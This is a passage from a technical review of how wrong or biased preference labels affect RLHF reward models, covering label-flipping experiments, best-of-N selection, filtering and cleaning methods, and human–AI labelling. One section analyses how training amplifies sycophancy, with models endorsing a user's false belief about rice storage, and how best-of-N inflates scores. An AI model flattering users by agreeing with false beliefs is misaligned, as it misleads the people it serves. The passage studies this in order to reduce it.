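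An experiment could separate real preferences about style from failures to notice errors. Annotators would compare some pairs with the same content in different styles, such as with and without headings, and other pairs in which one answer contains a known error. After they choose, the researchers would point out any errors and ask them to choose again. If annotators still prefer the answer with headings, they probably do prefer that presentation. If they abandon a confident answer once they know it is wrong, their original label reflected a failure to notice the error and shouldn't be used to train a reward model to favor confidence.

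## Deliberately corrupted and cleaned labels

Researchers can measure how much wrong labels harm a reward model by reversing "chosen" and "rejected" on a known share of pairs and training on the result. Wu did this with HH-RLHF, in a separate experiment from the study of swapped choices, which left the recorded labels intact. Wu made five versions of the 160,800 training labels, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% flipped at random. Flipping 50% makes the labels no better than chance. Wu trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion, and kept the original labels on the 8,552 test pairs.

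### Smaller gaps in a similar order

Flipping labels shrank the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. The gap halved with 16.3% of labels flipped for the small model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, fell only slightly at first. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%, where it reached chance.

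Wu concludes that bad labels can weaken the reward signal without showing up in the usual accuracy test. But a smaller gap between two answers' scores isn't necessarily damage, because a reward model trained on noisier labels should give less confident predictions. Suppose 69% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, which gives a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.80. Flipping a quarter of the labels cuts A's share to 59.5% and the gap to 0.38. If 95% prefer A, flipping 15% of the labels halves the gap. A still scores higher in both cases. The developer can undo the shrinkage by lowering the penalty weight β, because halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty. The larger model's halving point of 32.6% is later than a perfect fit would give by this arithmetic, so the model may have been overconfident as well as robust.

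Changes in which answer the model prefers matter more than the drop in accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, the small model changed its choice on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would happen without any flipping, because models trained on identical labels from different random starting points also disagree on some pairs.

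Flipping labels also made the scores depend more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Even the model trained on random labels tended to rank longer answers higher. Random errors in the labels can therefore strengthen a reward model's bias toward longer answers, perhaps because length is easier to learn than quality when the labels are noisy.

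Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four datasets and tested reward models with up to seven billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, so the paper overstates their robustness when it says performance was unaffected until 30–40% were flipped. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 78.9% of it means about 55%, five points better than guessing. The 78.9% figure came from a seven-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, while a model one twentieth its size kept 88.6% on the same data. This counts against Wu's suggestion that larger reward models may tolerate more bad labels.

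### What the best-of-N test measures

Wu also tested whether corrupted reward models choose worse answers. In best-of-N, a developer generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to choose the best from sets of one to 64 answers, and scored the choices with the model trained on unflipped labels. As the sets grew, the score rose by 0.335 when the unflipped model also made the choices, but hardly rose when the model trained on coin-toss labels made them.

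Every reward model, including the one trained on coin tosses, gave higher scores to the responses it chose as N grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. It happens largely because the highest of 64 scores will normally exceed the highest of eight, whatever the scores measure. The result is still a useful warning to developers who judge progress by the reward alone.

The test measures how far a model has moved from the original labels, which also contain errors. If Anthropic's annotators rewarded web addresses that did not work, a model trained on the unflipped labels may reward them too, and Wu's test would count that as quality. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong, citing the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. That estimate looks low, because 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 24.5% if both groups err independently and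 equally often. If that many labels were already wrong, flipping 16.3% of all labels would leave about 33% wrong, since some flips would correct existing errors.

### Close pairs and clear pairs

In another version, Wu chose which 30% of labels to flip. Flipping the labels on pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, and the small model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs. When the flipped pairs were those with the largest gaps, the signal stayed mostly intact and the small model changed its choice on 23%. Wu considers this worrying because annotators may be most likely to accept a swapped choice when two answers are close.

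The result is the opposite of what the Bradley–Terry formula suggests. Flipping every label moves the gap between the scores of A and B from 0.20 to −0.20 if 55% of annotators prefer A, but from 2.94 to −2.94 if 95% do, which ought to do much more harm.

Other evidence suggests that labels on close pairs carry little information, so corrupting them loses little. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) sorted HH-RLHF pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores and had GPT-4 relabel a sample of 512. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest. Wu does not explain whose scores determined which pairs were close, so researchers need to repeat Wu's finding with a documented method before developers rely on it.

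### How training enlarges a shared bias

Random flips pull the share of annotators who prefer an answer towards 50%, but they don't reverse a majority unless they affect more than half the labels. A shared bias can reverse one much sooner. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens next, using prompts in which the user states a false belief. Ideal RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

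$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a user writes that cooked rice keeps for two weeks, and the language model at first agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in 80%. All agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another. Attentive annotators choose the correction 69% of the time. If they stop reading on 30% of comparisons and follow a habit, training with β = 0.1 gives these results:

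| Habit on 30% of comparisons | Annotators' choices that favour the correction | Model's answers that agree after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 69% | Under 0.1% |
| Pick at random | 63% | 0.1% |
| Pick the agreeing answer | 48% | 33% |

Random picking does almost no harm here. The shared habit puts the agreeing answer ahead by only 0.07, but training still raises agreement from 20% to 33%, and halving β would raise it to 49%.

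Best-of-N can enlarge the bias even more, because it uses only the order of the scores. With 16 answers, the chance that at least one agrees with the user is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or 97%. In this simplified example, an agreeing answer always wins if there is one, however small its lead in score. Real scores also depend on other qualities, so the effect would be weaker.

Shapira and colleagues show that average scores reliably predict whether agreement will rise or fall only when training is gentle. For example, suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth is very persuasive and scores 2. Mild training (β = 1) lowers agreement from 20% to 13%, but stronger training (β = 0.1) favors the rare persuasive answers so heavily that agreement rises above 99%. A developer who checked for sycophancy only after mild training would miss this increase.

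Balancing the topics in a dataset doesn't remove the bias either. An annotator who favours agreement may reward a model for endorsing a left-wing user's mistake in one conversation and a right-wing user's in the next. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when people label answers to their own prompts, as Anthropic's early annotators did, because they may share the belief in the prompt.

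They did test how often existing reward models favour agreement. For each prompt with a false belief, they produced 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. With best-of-N, agreement became more common on those prompts as N grew, and less common on the others. This is good evidence for the second half of the argument, that training follows the reward. The experiment did not vary the labels, so it can't show that annotators' bias caused the reward models to favour agreement.

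Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement from rising. In the rice example, a penalty of 0.07 would keep agreement at 20%, whereas accurate labels would have nearly eliminated it. The developer would also need a reliable way to recognise false beliefs, and could use it to correct the labels instead.

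### Dropping disputed pairs

Many developers remove the pairs on which annotators disagree, assuming that the labels on the remaining pairs are more accurate. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this assumption by training a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 summary pairs from OpenAI's summarisation data. One set contained the pairs with the highest agreement, one contained those with the lowest, one was chosen to cover a range of agreement levels, and one was selected at random.

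The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on new pairs, and the one trained on pairs with the lowest agreement was the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor argue that unanimous pairs often have an obvious difference in quality, so a model trained only on them learns superficial lessons. It learns more from pairs with subtler differences, provided people can still judge them.

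The choice between a range and a random selection is less clear. Gooding and Mansoor also measured how well each model's scores matched experts' rankings of news summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Pairs used in training | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
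| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The random selection has the best average, 0.63, while the set with a range of agreement levels and the highest-agreement set tie at 0.57. The model trained on the range was also much worse than two of the others at recognising whether a summary matched its source. The study supports avoiding the most disputed pairs, but not the extra work of balancing agreement levels.

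Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, found a similar pattern in a very different task. Fifty people judged each pair of clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. For walking, training on 100 random pairs reached 87% of the performance achieved with the task's true reward, compared with 56% for the 100 pairs people agreed on most and 49% for the 100 they agreed on least. Random pairs also did best for standing. For running, the highest-agreement pairs were slightly ahead, but within the normal variation between training runs. The highest- and lowest-agreement sets shared 27 pairs, so the true difference between them may be larger.

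Lin and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about filtering. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, dropped the pairs whose two responses it scored most similarly, and trained again. For three language models, the best filtered version kept 40–60% of the pairs and beat the version trained on everything by 5 to 11 percentage points, with GPT-4 as judge. Keeping fewer pairs than that tended to lower the results, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

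These results are compatible, because dropping the closest half is a milder filter than keeping only the pairs with the highest agreement. But Lin and colleagues' gains may not come from better labels. Filtering left the reward models' accuracy on test pairs about the same and made them more confident. Larger score gaps change the language model more at the same β, so lowering β alone might have produced some of the improvement. Their filter also ignores the direction of the gap, so it keeps a pair with a large gap even when the label looks plainly wrong.

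### Removing labels or reversing them

When a label does look wrong, the developer can delete the pair or reverse the label. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by direct preference optimisation on each cleaned version. One of the best methods used six public reward models as a committee and treated a label as unreliable if more than half of them disagreed with it. These are the average scores that a separate reward model gave to the trained models' answers:

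| Dataset | Not cleaned | Doubtful pairs removed | Doubtful labels reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing unreliable labels improved the results on all four datasets, while reversing them made the results worse on three. One reason is that for many of these pairs, neither label is correct. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports pairs in HH-RLHF in which both answers gave harmful advice, such as how to cheat in exams. The annotator had no "both are bad" option and had to choose one, so reversing the label rewards the other harmful answer.

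Reversing flagged labels also depends more on the committee's accuracy than removing them does. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the committee flags 250, of which 150 are wrong. Removing the flagged labels leaves 50 wrong out of 750, or 6.7%. Reversing them corrects 150 labels but makes 100 correct ones wrong. With the 50 the committee missed, 150 of the 1,000 are then wrong, or 15%. If the committee instead flagged 200 labels, 180 of them wrong, the error rates would be 2.5% after removal and 4% after reversal, and reversal would keep 200 more pairs.

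Yeh and Li recommend removing roughly 20–30% of the data, but their results don't support one figure for every dataset. With one method on UltraFeedback, scores fell steadily as they removed more data. They acknowledge that without known correct labels they can't tell how many of the removed labels were wrong. The judges are all models, so the committee may have selected pairs that other reward models score highly.

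Part of the benefit of cleaning may come from removing dull or vague prompts rather than wrong labels. One method ignored the labels and kept 6,000 prompts that a program rated as complex. It raised the score on HH-RLHF from 6.00 to 6.72 and on PKU-SafeRLHF from 6.32 to 7.03. Lin and colleagues compared their filter with random removal, but Yeh and Li's 13 methods did not include that control.

### Weighting annotators

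A developer who knows how reliable each annotator is could keep everybody's labels and give some more weight. For independent votes on a question with one right answer, the best weight for someone who is right with probability $p$ is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An annotator who is right 90% of the time then counts 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time.

$p$ is hard to measure. Estimating it from agreement with the majority rewards shared errors. If four annotators believe that rice keeps for two weeks and a food scientist disagrees, the scientist gets the lowest weight. Scoring annotators on questions with checked answers avoids this problem for facts, but not for matters of taste. There is little evidence on whether such weights improve a reward model for language. In the lottery among PRISM's annotators, weighting them by demographics gained only about two percentage points,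 and those weights were not meant to favour accurate people.

### Curation by people and AI judges

Models can label far more pairs than people can, so some developers use people mainly to guide the models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 million pairs collected this way. Annotators first labelled a small set under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with the human labels as examples in the prompt. In each of eight rounds, the researchers looked for new pairs similar to those their current reward model got wrong. In the last stage, models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without human help.

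The researchers tested parts of this process separately. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score on reward-model benchmarks by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to the gain from models alone. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better without help.

A further test suggests that human judgement was valuable mainly when people checked things:

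| What annotators had | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---:|
| The conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | +3.2 |

The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the first gain could be chance. The last gain is too large to be explained by such differences. It also reflects the combined work of people and AI, since the annotators could consult language models.

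Unlike Yeh and Li, Liu and colleagues got better results by reversing discarded labels. Adding reversed pairs from the 14 million they had discarded raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. They filtered the pairs with a reward model trained on human-checked labels, which may have identified wrong labels accurately enough for reversing them to help.

The developer can also send each pair to an AI judge or to human annotators, depending on which is likely to judge it better. Gooding and Mansoor suggest automatic labels for obvious differences, such as bad grammar, and human labels for subtler ones. Suppose half the pairs depend on facts, where the AI judge is right 95% of the time and annotators 70%, and half depend on users' tastes, where the AI judge is right 60% of the time and annotators 75%. Annotators alone would be right on 72.5% of pairs and the AI judge alone on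 77.5%. Sending every pair to the better judge would give 85%, and sending a fifth of each kind to the wrong one would still give 81%. To learn which judge is better on each kind of pair, the developer needs a sample that both have labelled and that someone has checked carefully.

Confidence is a poor basis for routing, because a judge can be confident about an error it shares with other models. Yeh and Li found that a single judge, GPT-4o, was less useful for cleaning than the committee. Removing the labels GPT-4o disagreed with lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.51 to 5.66.

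Even the strongest models fall short of people on some open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Such tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The models did the work rather than judging it, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI labels.

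A developer should also check whether an AI judge favours answers from its own model. That preference would mostly cancel out when both answers come from that model, but not when one comes from a person or a rival model. Those comparisons are safer with human annotators or a judge from a different developer.
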